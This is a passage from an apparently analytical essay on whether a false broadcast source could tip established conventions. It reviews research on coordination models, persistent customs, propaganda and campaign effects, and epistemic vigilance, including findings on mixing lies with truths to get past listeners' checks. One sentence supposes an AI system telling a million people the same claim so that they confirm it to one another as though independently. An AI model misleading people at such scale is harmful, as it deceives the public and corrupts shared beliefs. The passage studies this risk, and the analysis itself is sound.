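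In the model itself, the return x differs from person to person. Any change in a person's return combines a common shock that affects everyone with a shock that affects only him. He sees the total change but not the two parts, so he has to guess how others are doing. Morris and Yildiz define his "rank belief" as the probability he assigns to another person's return being lower than his own.

When returns improve moderately, a person attributes part of his own gain to luck and concludes that he is doing better than most. Suppose his return is 0.63 and he thinks 70 per cent of people have lower returns. If he suspects that only people with higher returns than his will invest, he expects 30 per cent to invest. The value of investing is his return plus the share of people who invest, minus 1. He therefore expects 0.63 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.07 and does not invest.

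He reasons differently after a very large improvement. Morris and Yildiz assume that the common shock has fat tails, so an extreme change is much more likely to come from something that affects everyone than from one person's luck. He therefore attributes nearly all of his gain to the common shock and has almost no idea whether he gained more or less than others. He is then close to what Morris and Yildiz call a uniform rank belief, in which he thinks he is equally likely to be anywhere in the ranking. Even if he suspects that only those above him will invest, he expects about half of people to do so, and investing is worth 0.63 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.13. Everyone with a larger shock can reason the same way, so no reasonable guess about the others justifies staying out.

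If others are evenly split, investing pays when x is above one half, which is also when it is risk-dominant. If x is below one half and conditions suddenly get much worse, the same reasoning leads people to stop investing. A large shock thus moves people towards the risk-dominant action.

A switch can also happen without a large shock if conditions reach a critical level. In one of Morris and Yildiz's examples, a rank belief never exceeds about 0.74. Someone whose return is above 0.74 can expect enough others to invest, even if he suspects that only those with higher returns will, so he invests no matter how gradually conditions improved. This critical level is well below 1, the return at which he would invest whatever the others did.

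Between these triggers, either action may be reasonable. Morris and Yildiz assume that people then keep doing what most people did in the previous period for as long as they can justify it. They simulate an economy in which the average return falls from 0.5 to 0.35. If it falls gradually, nearly everyone keeps investing, but if the same fall comes suddenly after a long good period, nearly everyone stops and the crisis lasts.

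The result about large shocks depends on the fat tails, and it disappears if common and individual shocks both follow a normal distribution. Morris and Yildiz also concede that common shocks to an economy tend to be much smaller than individual ones. Changes in GDP have a standard deviation of about 0.02, compared with an estimated 0.45 for shocks to the productivity of individual firms. Taken literally, their mechanism would matter only for extremely large common shocks, though they suggest that the individual shocks could instead represent small errors in how people observe the economy.

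The shocks in this model affect only payoffs. Nobody sends a message, and everyone knows their own return, so a false report could not persuade people that investing had become better for them. At most, it could make them very unsure of one another, which, going by the model, would push them towards the risk-dominant action. Confusion might therefore help dislodge a convention with a tipping threshold below one half, but it would tend to strengthen one with a threshold above that.

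The model also makes it harder to tell what an announcement achieved. The usual explanation for a sudden switch is that a public event, such as Mario Draghi's 2012 promise to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, gave people common knowledge. Morris and Yildiz doubt this, because people are surely less certain of what others are thinking after a large shock. If they are right, people may credit an announcement made during a crisis with a change that the crisis would have caused anyway.

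### Evidence of persistence

Farm leases provide some of the best field evidence that customs can persist where people are free to depart from them. Under a cropshare contract, a landlord rents out a farm for a fixed share of the harvest. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, examined 935 such contracts from a 1995 survey of Illinois farmers. In about four out of five, the tenant kept exactly half of the corn.

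In the north of the state, almost all farms split the harvest equally between landlord and tenant, whatever their soil, although the best farms in a single county can be nearly twice as productive as the worst. A landlord with better soil should be able to find a tenant who will accept a smaller share, since a smaller share of a larger harvest can be worth as much. In the south, where the land is poorer on average, tenants usually got two thirds or three fifths. Most southern tenants got a larger share than northern tenants even on soil of the same quality. Wages don't explain this difference, because they were lower in the south. The other terms didn't offset it either, since most contracts split the cost of seed and fertiliser equally or left it all to the tenant.

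Young and Burke conclude that local custom influences what landlords and tenants consider fair. They begin with the economist Alfred Marshall, who compared custom to the force that holds raindrops on the edge of a window frame until someone shakes the window violently and they all fall together. Their data come from a survey of a single year, so they cannot show how the custom responded to past shocks. The economists Douglas Allen and Dean Lueck offer another explanation, that using only a few simple shares is an efficient way to give both sides the right incentives.

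The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of a convention that outlived its reasons, but the example is disputed. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY had survived, although the Dvorak layout was better, because typists had learned it and manufacturers made machines for those typists. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak. If they are right, hysteresis isn't needed to explain why typists stayed with QWERTY.

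Experiments can show more directly what happens after conditions change. Morris and Yildiz cite a 2015 laboratory study by Julian Romero that confirmed hysteresis in coordination games whose payoffs changed over time. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, followed 286 people in Spain for a month. Each day the players joined new groups of six, and each player received 100 points and could give some of them to a common pot. If the group gave at least 300 in total, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise they risked losing it all. For one set of players, the risk was 90 per cent for fourteen days and then 60 per cent for another fourteen, and for the other set the order was reversed.

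When the risk rose, players immediately gave about as much as those who had faced the high risk from the start, but they adjusted more slowly when it fell. On the first day after the fall they gave an average of 49.3 points, compared with 46.7 among players who had known only the low risk, and their contributions then declined by about a third of a point a day. The difference between the two immediate responses was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.051), but the difference between the later trends was significant (p = 0.017).

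Among groups facing the same high risk, those that had faced it from the beginning reached the target 82 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those that had faced the low risk first. So a norm formed under one set of conditions still affected people under another. This effect was weaker than the lock-in in the payment example, because the norm wore away. The game is also not a pure coordination problem, because each player would rather give less and let the others make up the difference.

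Szekely and colleagues also asked the players what they would give under different assumptions about the rest of their group. The average was 34 points if most of the others gave less than 50 and thought this was all anyone should give. It rose to 44 if most gave at least 50 but didn't think people should, and to 49 if most thought people should but didn't do so themselves. If most did both, it was 52. Changing only what people expect others to do would therefore leave in place their expectations about what others approve of, which had a larger effect in this experiment.

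### Harmful conventions persist too

Hysteresis would protect a harmful new convention as well as a good old one. Suppose a source has tricked the town into using an app that is worth only half as much as cash, so b is 0.5. Everyone would be better off if the whole town went back to cash, but because b is above 1/9, nobody gains by going back alone. The town would keep using the app even if the source said nothing more, so a source that can keep trying needs to succeed only once.

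The more people need to coordinate, the harder it is to replace a convention with a better one. *Understanding Norm Change* (De, Nau and Gelfand, 2017) models societies that differ in how much people lose by not matching one another. Suppose that the existing norm has a payoff of 1 and a better one has a payoff of 1.5. If people who fail to match get nothing, the better norm takes over only once 40 per cent follow it. If they still get half the payoff of the norm they follow, 20 per cent is enough. If they keep more than two thirds, people switch even if no one else has. In the paper's simulations, people who most needed to coordinate also became the least willing to try anything new.

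Correcting a false belief may not undo its effects either. In the banking model in *Inside Money, Procyclical Leverage, and Banking Catastrophes* (Brummitt, Sethi and Watts, 2014), good news about the value of bonds leads banks to borrow to buy more of them. If bad news then returns everyone's beliefs to where they started, the banks still have the debts, and the whole system can collapse. The model concerns beliefs about bonds rather than about what other people will do, but people who expect others to change may also do things that are hard to reverse. For example, a shopkeeper who has thrown away his till will not go back to cash just because the broadcaster has apologised.

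A convention that is worse for everyone is often easier to leave than it was to enter. With b at 0.5, the source had to make people expect that more than 67 per cent would use the app, but people who want cash back need only 33 per cent to return to it. This advantage disappears if a mismatch hurts one side much more than the other. In Lewis's game with the −26 payoff, players will abandon the better option once they think their partners are more than 10 per cent likely to do so. To bring them back, someone would have to make them more than 90 per cent sure that their partners would return too.

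## What propaganda and political campaigns have been found to change

In the payment example, a false report changed the town's convention only if more than 44 per cent of the cash users believed it. The optimistic argument's third premise, that one source persuades few people, implies that a real broadcaster would usually convince a much smaller share. Most of the evidence on this premise comes from elections, where campaigns spend large sums on persuasion and researchers can check whether it worked.

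### The idea of minimal effects

Few scholars between the two world wars had measured the effects of propaganda, though many assumed it was powerful. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet tried to measure them during the American presidential election of 1940 by interviewing about 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, once a month from May to November. In *The People's Choice* (1944), they reported that the campaign mostly strengthened existing preferences and moved only about 8 per cent of the interviewees from one candidate to the other.

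The communications researcher Joseph Klapper argued in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957) and in a 1960 book that the mass media work alongside other influences, such as family and friends, and usually reinforce what people already think. Researchers came to call this view minimal effects, meaning that mass persuasion usually changes few people, and only slightly.

The view had critics from early on. Todd Gitlin objected in 1978 that the studies by Lazarsfeld's group only partly supported it (Bennett and Iyengar 2008). Iyengar and Simon accept that the view has some validity for persuasion, but point out that campaigns can also change who votes, which issues voters have in mind and how they judge the candidates. A campaign could win without persuading anyone if it got more of its supporters to vote.

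### Canvassing, leaflets and television spots

By the 2010s, most reviews of the research had rejected the view that political campaigns have minimal effects on voters. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pointed out that most of the evidence against this view came from observational studies, from primaries, or from research that measured opinions long before election day. They combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine studies of their own, seven of them randomised.

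They worked with a national canvassing organisation for their own studies. Voters first filled in a long online survey on many subjects, so they had little reason to connect it with the canvasser who came to the door later. The canvasser either argued for a candidate or delivered a placebo message, and everyone who had answered the door then received another survey. Only these people were compared, so both groups were equally easy to find at home.

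Kalla and Broockman's best guess from the earlier experiments was that contact in the last two months before a general election changes the vote of about one in 800 people contacted. The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175. When they added their own studies, personal contact such as canvassing and phone calls raised a candidate's support by an average of 0.58 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

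The canvassers were capable of persuading voters. In Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points. It also had an effect in general elections when it contacted voters early enough, but this effect didn't last. The table gives the estimates, in percentage points, from the four studies that followed voters over time. Only the estimates in the first column of figures are statistically distinguishable from zero.

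| Election and method | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislature, mail | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Governor, television | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ohio Senate, canvassing | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| State legislature special election, canvassing | 5.8 | 1.9 | not tested |

Kalla and Broockman attribute the decay to party labels and competing messages. A canvasser may tell a voter something new in June, but by November the voter has probably heard it from the news, along with the other side's answer, and knows each candidate's party. Contact did change votes in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to rely on. In North Carolina, canvassers also left leaflets about a non-partisan state supreme court election, which raised support for the candidate by roughly 9 points.

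An established convention gives people a clearer cue than a party label, because they can see what everyone around them is doing. If this explanation carries over from votes to conventions, a single source should influence unsettled practices much more than established ones.

Targeting can help somewhat. In Ohio the organisation used its early experiments to find the kinds of voters who responded, then concentrated on them. Support for its presidential candidate rose by about 2.75 points among those it reached. Kalla and Broockman are cautious about this figure because it comes from a before-and-after comparison, which requires stronger assumptions than a randomised experiment.

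Small average effects could also hide large effects that differ between groups. For example, an advertisement might win over independents but drive away the other party's supporters. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, looked for such differences during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they showed a new sample of Americans either one or two current campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance, then asked them about the candidates. They ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 people in all.

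The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in twenty changing their rating by one point. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree, and attacks worked about as well as praise. An undated *Errata* note, based on a recalculation from the archived data, corrects eight numbers in the paper but none of its conclusions.

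Advertisements moved ratings by 0.123 points more in the general election than in the primaries, although under Kalla and Broockman's account party labels should have made them less effective. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence against their account, but it leaves some doubt about whether party labels explain why persuasion fails.

Researchers asked these viewers to watch as part of a survey and questioned them straight afterwards. At home, the viewers might not have watched. In a more natural test, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) bought more than 1.1 million advertising impressions and compared the Democratic vote share across precincts. They also found a very small effect.

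### Russian accounts in 2016

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, posted on Twitter through accounts that posed as Americans during the 2016 campaign. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, asked whether people who saw more of these posts changed their views more than others did. Respondents let the researchers examine their Twitter accounts and answered surveys in April, in October and shortly after the election, according to a New York University summary, *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (2023).

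Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during the 2016 US election and changes in attitudes or voting. Trinity College Dublin's *Voting behaviour and exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns during 2016 US election* reports that 1 per cent of the users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures, and that strong Republicans saw about nine times as many posts as Democrats or independents. This may be one reason for the result, since posts in favour of the Republican candidate could do little to change the votes of people who already supported him.

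The study is observational, covers one platform, and provides little evidence of what would have happened if the posts had reached everyone equally. The researchers warn against concluding that the Russian campaign had no other effects. For example, it might have made Americans less confident that their fellow citizens would accept the result of an election. That would be a change in second-order belief, which a survey about candidates and policies could miss.

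### Propaganda in Germany and Rwanda

Strong propaganda effects seem more likely to be found in the rise of the Nazis than among American voters, who hear from two well-funded parties and a free press. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, collected data on Hitler's speeches from 1927 to 1933 and estimated their effect on the Nazi vote at five national elections. Hitler chose carefully where to speak, so simply comparing the vote in places he did and didn't visit would have mixed the effect of a speech with the effect of whatever drew him there. Selb and Munzert instead compared the change in the vote in places he visited with the change in similar places he didn't.

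A study found that Hitler's speeches had a negligible effect on votes. The exception, according to the summary quoted in The Forward's *Hitler's speeches may not have helped Nazis ascend to power*, was the 1932 presidential runoff, which Hitler lost after an unusually short, intense and one-sided campaign. However, comparing places can miss any influence that reached the whole country at once. If newspapers carried a speech from Munich to Hamburg, and it won as many votes in both cities, comparing them would show no effect.

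The effect of radio is easier to isolate, because whether a part of Germany could receive it had little to do with politics. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) used these differences in reception to study what happened when control of the stations changed. Until 1933, political news on the radio leaned against the Nazis, and they did worse where people could hear it. In an earlier version of the paper, Adena and colleagues reported that after the Nazis took control of the stations, their broadcasts wiped out this disadvantage within a month.

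A source can therefore have a measurable effect on millions of people, and the effect can reverse quickly when someone else takes control of the source. But radio's effect was limited both when it opposed the Nazis and when it supported them. Years of unfriendly broadcasts did not stop them from becoming the largest party in the Reichstag. In March 1933, when they controlled the radio and the police and had imprisoned many of their opponents, they still won only 44 per cent of the vote.

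Once the Nazis were in power, radio helped the party recruit members and led ordinary people to attack Jews and denounce them to the authorities. Adena and colleagues found that antisemitic broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had historically been strong and backfired where it had been weak. The broadcasts seem to have encouraged people who were already hostile more than they converted others. For a convention, this means that the number of people a source can win over depends heavily on how many already want what it proposes.

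Rwanda is the other case that people often cite as proof of what propaganda can do. During the 1994 genocide, the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) encouraged violence against the Tutsi minority. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages with good and poor reception, and estimated that the station was responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly a tenth of the violence. RTLM also increased militia violence in neighbouring villages, and this effect was larger than its direct effect in villages where people could hear it.

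In 2007, the political scientist Scott Straus had already questioned the usual claims that the broadcasts directly caused the violence to begin across the country and that they mobilised most of those who took part. He had examined the broadcasts' timing, content and reach, and interviewed perpetrators. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence* (2019), he again concluded that radio's effects were marginal and conditional, though it instigated certain attacks, particularly in and around the capital.

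The two accounts are fairly close. If a tenth of the violence was due to the station, nine tenths would have happened without it, which fits Straus's claim that radio was not the main cause. The estimate of a tenth is uncertain because it is based on where people could receive the station, and many of those people may not have listened. Still, an effect of 51,000 perpetrators is enormous, and it is "marginal" only as a share of the total.

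How the broadcasts worked matters more for conventions. In a 2012 version of his paper, Yanagizawa-Drott set out a model in which mass media can increase participation by helping people coordinate, in addition to any direct effect of the content. A man who is willing to join a militia attack only if others do might join after learning from a broadcast that others are likely to, without changing his mind about anything else. The large spillovers are consistent with this model, but also with simpler explanations, such as militias recruiting in neighboring villages.

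### Years of partisan television

The best evidence that one source can persuade many people comes from the spread of Fox News, a conservative American cable channel that began broadcasting in October 1996. Cable companies added it town by town, so only some towns had it by the 2000 election. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News effect*, compared how the vote had changed since 1996 in towns with and without the channel. The Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns that had it.

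Most people in those towns didn't watch the channel, so this seemingly minimal effect on whole towns implies a larger one on viewers. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News convinced between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience. The upper estimate is a larger share than any campaign experiment has suggested. Even the effect on whole towns could matter in an election as close as that of 2000, which was decided by 537 votes in Florida.

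DellaVigna and Kaplan could not tell whether the effect would last. Viewers might have taken a slanted channel at face value at first and learned to discount it later, or they might have gone on being persuaded.

*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) uses channel numbers to study a longer period. People watch a channel more when it has a favourable position in the cable line-up, and these positions are unrelated to the local characteristics that predict how people vote. Where a better position led viewers to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share among them rose by 0.3 percentage points.

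Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model in which people choose news that suits their views, and that news shifts their views. According to Benton's *A New study shows that Fox News is more powerful*, the model implies that Fox News added 3.59 percentage points to the Republican share of the two-party presidential vote in 2004 and 6.34 points in 2008. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the effects were larger than he and Martin had expected.

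These figures depend on the model in a way that the 0.3 points do not, because nobody observed an America without Fox News in 2008. If they are roughly right, a source that people choose to watch for years can have far more effect than an advertisement they see once, and the third premise is too strong for long exposure. But 6 points after twelve years is still much less than the change in expectations needed to overturn most established conventions.

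### Opposing messages that cancel out

The American political scientist John Zaller argued in 1996 that the mass media often have large effects, which researchers miss because people hear opposing messages that cancel out. Suppose each party's advertising would win 5 per cent of the vote if the other party stayed silent. If both advertise equally, the vote totals don't change, and a researcher comparing polls from before and after the campaign will wrongly conclude that advertising does nothing.

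Kalla and Broockman point out that randomised experiments answer part of this objection. A rival campaign doesn't know which voters are in the treatment group, so it can't direct its reply at them alone. In the example, withholding one party's advertisements from a random half of the voters would reveal an effect of 5 points. Kalla and Broockman found an effect close to zero, which means the average cannot be small because individual contacts have large effects in opposite directions.

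But voters in both groups still hear from both sides of the campaign. These experiments show what one more message adds for people who have already heard both sides, not how people would respond if they had heard only one. Kalla and Broockman think voters are hard to persuade partly because they hear competing messages, so by their reasoning a source without competitors should persuade more people.

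The historical evidence is mostly consistent with this. Hitler's speeches had an effect only in the most one-sided of the campaigns that Selb and Munzert studied, and German radio helped whichever side controlled it. But one-sided propaganda backfired among unreceptive Germans, and most of the violence in Rwanda did not depend on RTLM. Zaller's objection therefore shows that the near-zero estimates are a poor guide to what a monopoly source could do, but not that such a source could persuade nearly everyone.

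A government that monopolizes information can usually also arrest people who disobey it, which changes their incentives as well as their expectations of one another. When people under such a government comply, it is hard to tell how much its broadcasts contributed.

### From votes to conventions

A voter in a secret ballot gains nothing by matching her neighbours, so she can vote for the Democrat she prefers even if she expects everyone else on her street to vote Republican. Studies of voting therefore measure almost only private beliefs. Conventions depend on what people expect of others, and none of the American studies tested how far one message can change those expectations.

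These findings show how little a source can expect to achieve by changing private preferences alone. The upper end of Kalla and Broockman's range is 1.66 points. Even if everyone the source persuaded switched to the new convention, an effect of that size could tip a population only if it was already within 1.66 points of the tipping threshold. Nearly everyone conforms to a well-established convention, so the distance is usually many times greater.

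People who change their behaviour can also influence others, an effect that experiments assigning individuals at random largely leave out because they compare one person with another. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge this limitation but consider it an advantage for their purposes, because they wanted to isolate the effect of the contact itself. In Rwanda, the spillovers in militia violence exceeded the direct effect, so the total effect was more than twice the direct effect. A multiplier of that size would still leave most established conventions far from their thresholds. It also may not apply to them, because people who try a new convention too early tend to go back to the old one, as they did in the naming experiment.

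Long exposure may have a larger effect than the experiments on canvassing and advertising found, because they mostly measured a single contact or viewing. Kalla and Broockman allow that many contacts could have a cumulative effect that one does not. On Martin and Yurukoglu's figures, Fox News added about half a percentage point a year to the Republican vote between 1996 and 2008. At that pace, a source would need about fifty years to move a quarter of the population, if its influence kept growing and no rival appeared. Conventions have lasted long enough for such slow change to matter, but few broadcasters have gone fifty years without competition.

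## How people check what they are told

Campaigns may persuade so few people partly because listeners check what they are told before believing it. Cognitive scientists call this epistemic vigilance. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argued in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans evolved it along with the ability to communicate. Hugo Mercier, a coauthor of the paper, later used the idea to explain why propaganda and advertising rarely change many minds. The optimistic argument's fourth premise, that people check what they are told, depends on this work. But these checks protect conventions only if they also work on claims about what other people will do.

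### Why listeners should have evolved checks

Listeners want to learn the truth, but speakers want to influence listeners, and a lie sometimes does that better than the truth. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them so often that listeners would do better to stop listening. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Mercier traced this argument to the biologist Richard Dawkins and a colleague, who held that communication lasts only if both sides benefit on average. Chimpanzees, for example, generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is. Mercier thinks this is because chimpanzees have little reason to trust each other. Humans depend on what others tell them for almost everything, so they must be able to tell good information from bad well enough to benefit overall.

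Sperber and colleagues compare the way people check what they are told to walking down a crowded street. People walk among strangers without hesitation, but they keep track of where everyone is going, usually without noticing, and become more alert if someone behaves oddly.

The words "on average" limit what the argument can prove. Suppose a listener hears 100 claims, gains 1 point from each of the 95 true ones and loses 10 points from each of the five lies. If he believes them all, he is still 45 points ahead. Evolution would favour a check that took little effort and caught some of the lies, but the argument gives no reason to expect one that caught them all. Because people's checks work in much the same way, a lie that gets past one person may get past many.

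Psychologists also disagree about whether people check first or believe first. In the early 1990s, Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if they had believed them by default. But in 2005 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements whose falsehood would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the effect disappeared. Sperber and colleagues conclude that people don't bother to check claims that make no difference to them. This answers Gilbert's argument, but it also means that people can accept a claim without checking it if it seems unimportant when they hear it.

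### The three checks

*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) describes three ways people check a message. They compare it with what they already believe, decide how far to trust its source, and evaluate any arguments for it.

The first check is whether a claim is plausible. Someone who hears that there is an elephant in his garden knows enough about elephants and gardens to doubt it. Sperber and colleagues think this check takes little extra effort, because a listener has to bring the relevant beliefs to mind anyway to understand the claim. In one kind of experiment, people estimate something like the length of the Nile and then see the estimate of someone just as well informed. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that they move only about a third of the way towards it on average. A person who guessed 5,000 miles and then saw a guess of 3,000 would settle on about 4,300, although 4,000 would be more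 reasonable. People give their own beliefs extra weight, perhaps because they assume that they know more than a stranger. If so, the experiment is as much about trust as about plausibility.

Trust depends on whether the source is competent and whether it means well. Even three-year-olds take both into account. In experiments that Sperber and colleagues review, they preferred to learn from people who had been right before, and from people they had seen or heard to be kind. Adults often rely on much less evidence. In a 2006 study by Willis and Todorov, people who saw a face for a tenth of a second judged its trustworthiness much as people with unlimited time did (the correlation was 0.73). People are also bad at spotting liars from their behaviour, even when the liars are three years old. Checking a source therefore works best when the listener knows its record and motives.

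The third check can change minds the most. When researchers give people a certain logic puzzle, most confidently give the wrong answer. According to Mercier, they usually accept the correct answer when someone shows them a sound argument for it.

### Why mass persuasion might fail

In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier applies these checks to mass persuasion. People who see an advertisement on the underground know little about the advertiser's competence, suspect its motives, and have no time for a long argument. They can judge the message only by its plausibility, so the advertisement works mainly on those who were already inclined to agree. This would explain why Nazi broadcasts had the most effect where antisemitism was already strong.

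Mercier thinks that people who are too tired or distracted to evaluate a message don't change their minds. He told 80,000 Hours that captors in the Korean War tried to persuade prisoners by starving and beating them and making them read Mao for hours, and that it did not work. This suggests that people don't have to switch vigilance on, since exhausted people would then be easy to persuade.

Some false beliefs spread widely, but Mercier thinks that most have little effect on what people do. He distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide behaviour, from reflective beliefs, which people hold sincerely but rarely act on. An employee who sees his boss shredding documents is likely to keep quiet out of fear, whereas someone who believes that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 will often say so in public, although an agency capable of that could easily silence him. Mercier adds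 that such beliefs can raise people's standing among others who share them. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* describes groups in which dissenters are unwelcome and people seem to have given up their usual vigilance.

This distinction supports the optimistic case, because a convention depends on what people do. A shopkeeper can tell everyone that paper money is worthless and keep accepting it. But Mercier concedes that a false reflective belief can have dramatic social consequences if enough people hold it.

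Szegőfi (2025), in *Gaming epistemic vigilance*, thinks Mercier looks for the effects of propaganda in the wrong place. Studies that found little effect mostly counted votes or antisemitic attitudes. Szegőfi asks whether propaganda left some ordinary people too confused or weary to help their persecuted neighbours, but has no measurements from the period. If it did, propaganda could weaken conventions that depend on people objecting when someone breaks them, even if it persuaded nobody to break them.

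### Checks that evolved for small groups

Even if humans evolved good ways to check what they are told, these may not suit modern media. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, a critical response to *Not Born Yesterday*, points out that our ancestors did not face a stream of messages from competing strangers. Sperber and colleagues concede much of this, writing that the mechanisms are "not geared to filtering information transmitted on such a large scale".

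People find it hard to tell how many independent witnesses they have. If ten friends say that a restaurant has closed, their reports are much stronger evidence if each of them went there than if they all heard it from the same cousin. A listener may find out about the cousin in conversation, but is much less likely to discover a shared source when a report has passed through thousands of people. If an AI system told a million people the same thing, they could confirm it to one another as though each had found it out separately.

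In the 80,000 Hours interview, Mercier replies with a comparison to food. People's appetites evolved for scarcity and cheap calories now surround them, yet by his rough estimate even most overweight people eat only about 10 per cent too much. He thinks modern media mislead people to a similarly modest degree, and that people more often make the mistake of rejecting good information. For instance, most people who believe a false claim about vaccines have also heard the true one. Such stubbornness would protect an established convention from a false report. But eating 10 per cent too much every day is enough to make people overweight, and small errors could add up in the same way if one source misled people for years.

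Overloading people with contradictory claims seems to make them more uncertain without persuading them. Szegőfi and two colleagues showed 1,307 Americans a mock social media feed about sunscreen, with one true post and either one or five false ones. Those who saw five false posts rated the true one about 0.2 points less accurate on a seven-point scale than those who saw one, but their opinion of sunscreen was slightly higher. People who respond to confusion like this would probably keep following the convention they know, though they might also doubt a true report that others were ready to abandon it.

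### How a source can get past the checks

A source that expects people to check its claims can prepare for it. Mercier begins his book with a man who talked him out of twenty euros by claiming to be a hospital doctor without his wallet. Mercier explains that accusing a respectable-looking person of fraud is awkward. Traditions of Conflict takes the story to suggest that deception is common, because some people will always be willing to exploit conventions of politeness.

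Another method is to mix lies with truths. Defectors from Soviet-bloc intelligence services described this as standard practice, and Szegőfi and his colleagues tested it in three online experiments with 817 people. They presented claims about art, health, biology and history that most people found doubtful, either alone or with other claims that people found believable. On a six-point scale of accuracy, the doubtful claims averaged 2.69 alone and 3.33 with believable ones. It made no difference whether the believable claims came before or after, so the source did not have to earn trust first. Adding implausible claims of the same length didn't help, and neither did adding believable claims from a different speaker, which suggests that people were judging the source. When people could bet money on the doubtful claims, they did so 70 per cent of the time if the believable claims were included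 and 65 per cent of the time if they weren't.

The effect was reliable but modest, since 3.33 is still on the inaccurate side of the scale. In the researchers' simulations, it was largest when the audience knew little about the source, and it could not make a claim believable if people were almost certain it was false. A source caught lying may also lose the trust it has gained, but that protects people only from its later lies.

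Checking arguments has a weakness too, as an example from Sperber and colleagues shows. Andy tells Barbara he thinks their friend Steve has no girlfriend, and she replies that Steve has been going to New York a lot. Andy will probably take her word about the trips, and may then accept that Steve has a girlfriend there. If Barbara had made up the trips, her argument would have seemed just as good. Andy can judge whether the conclusion follows, but he has to rely on plausibility and trust for the facts. The logic puzzles don't test for this weakness because they contain everything needed to solve them. A fluent speaker or a chatbot can make more unfamiliar claims than any listener could check.

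Mercier replies that people do better when they can discuss what they are told. In the Nile experiments, the person who knew most tended to have more influence once people could discuss their answers and say, for example, that they had studied Egypt. But this helps only if such claims are true.

### Claims about what strangers will do

If a broadcaster announces that Americans now drive on the left, any driver can see from the traffic that this is false, and has a strong reason to check because believing it could be fatal. A claim that everyone will switch tomorrow is harder to dismiss because drivers can't check it against today's traffic. They would have to consider who was making the claim and why anyone else would go along with it.

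Suppose a broadcaster says that most people no longer trust the courts. Few listeners have been in a courtroom lately, and a visit wouldn't show them what most people think. A listener knows what he and his friends think, but they may not be typical. He can't easily judge the broadcaster by its record either, because he never finds out whether its earlier claims about strangers were true. The broadcaster might support its claim with a few shocking verdicts, but even if all of them are real, they are little evidence of what most people think. To check the claim, the listener would need a good opinion poll, and he would then have to decide whether to trust the pollster.

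Someone who hears that people no longer obey the courts may not bother to check, since believing it has no consequences for him. Mercier would probably call this a reflective belief, meaning one that has little effect on what a person does. The listener might repeat the claim at dinner and still sue his builder the next day. But the claim could matter a great deal to a witness deciding whether to testify, or to an official deciding whether to obey a ruling that he expects his colleagues to ignore. They have good reason to check it, but very little evidence to go on.

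Repetition can also make such a claim look better supported than it is. Sperber and colleagues note that people who pass on a common opinion often vouch only that it is common, and that others may go along with it without really believing it. If many people say that nobody trusts the courts, each repetition seems to be further evidence that it is true.

The fourth premise is therefore strong for conventions that people see in action every day and weak for those that depend on the unseen attitudes of strangers. Even a sceptical listener can be swayed, because he also has to guess what everyone else will believe. People tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves, which Szegőfi calls the third-person effect. In the payment example, 10 per cent of the town used the app and the threshold was one half. A cash user who didn't believe the false report, but thought that half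 of the other cash users did, would expect about 55 per cent of the town to use the app that day, so he would do best to use it too. If every cash user reasoned this way, the whole town would switch even though nobody believed the report.

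## When beliefs about other people move and private beliefs do not

In the last example, a whole town gave up cash because each person thought others believed a report that nobody actually believed. This is the most serious objection to the optimistic argument, because a source that persuades few people might still overturn a convention by changing what they think others believe. Andrighetto and Vriens (2022), in *A research agenda for the study of social norm change*, write that changing expectations is "arguably much easier" than changing personal beliefs about what people ought to do.

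### Majorities that don't know they are majorities

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people privately reject a norm but wrongly think that most others accept it. In 1968, for example, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020, *Misperceived Social Norms*).

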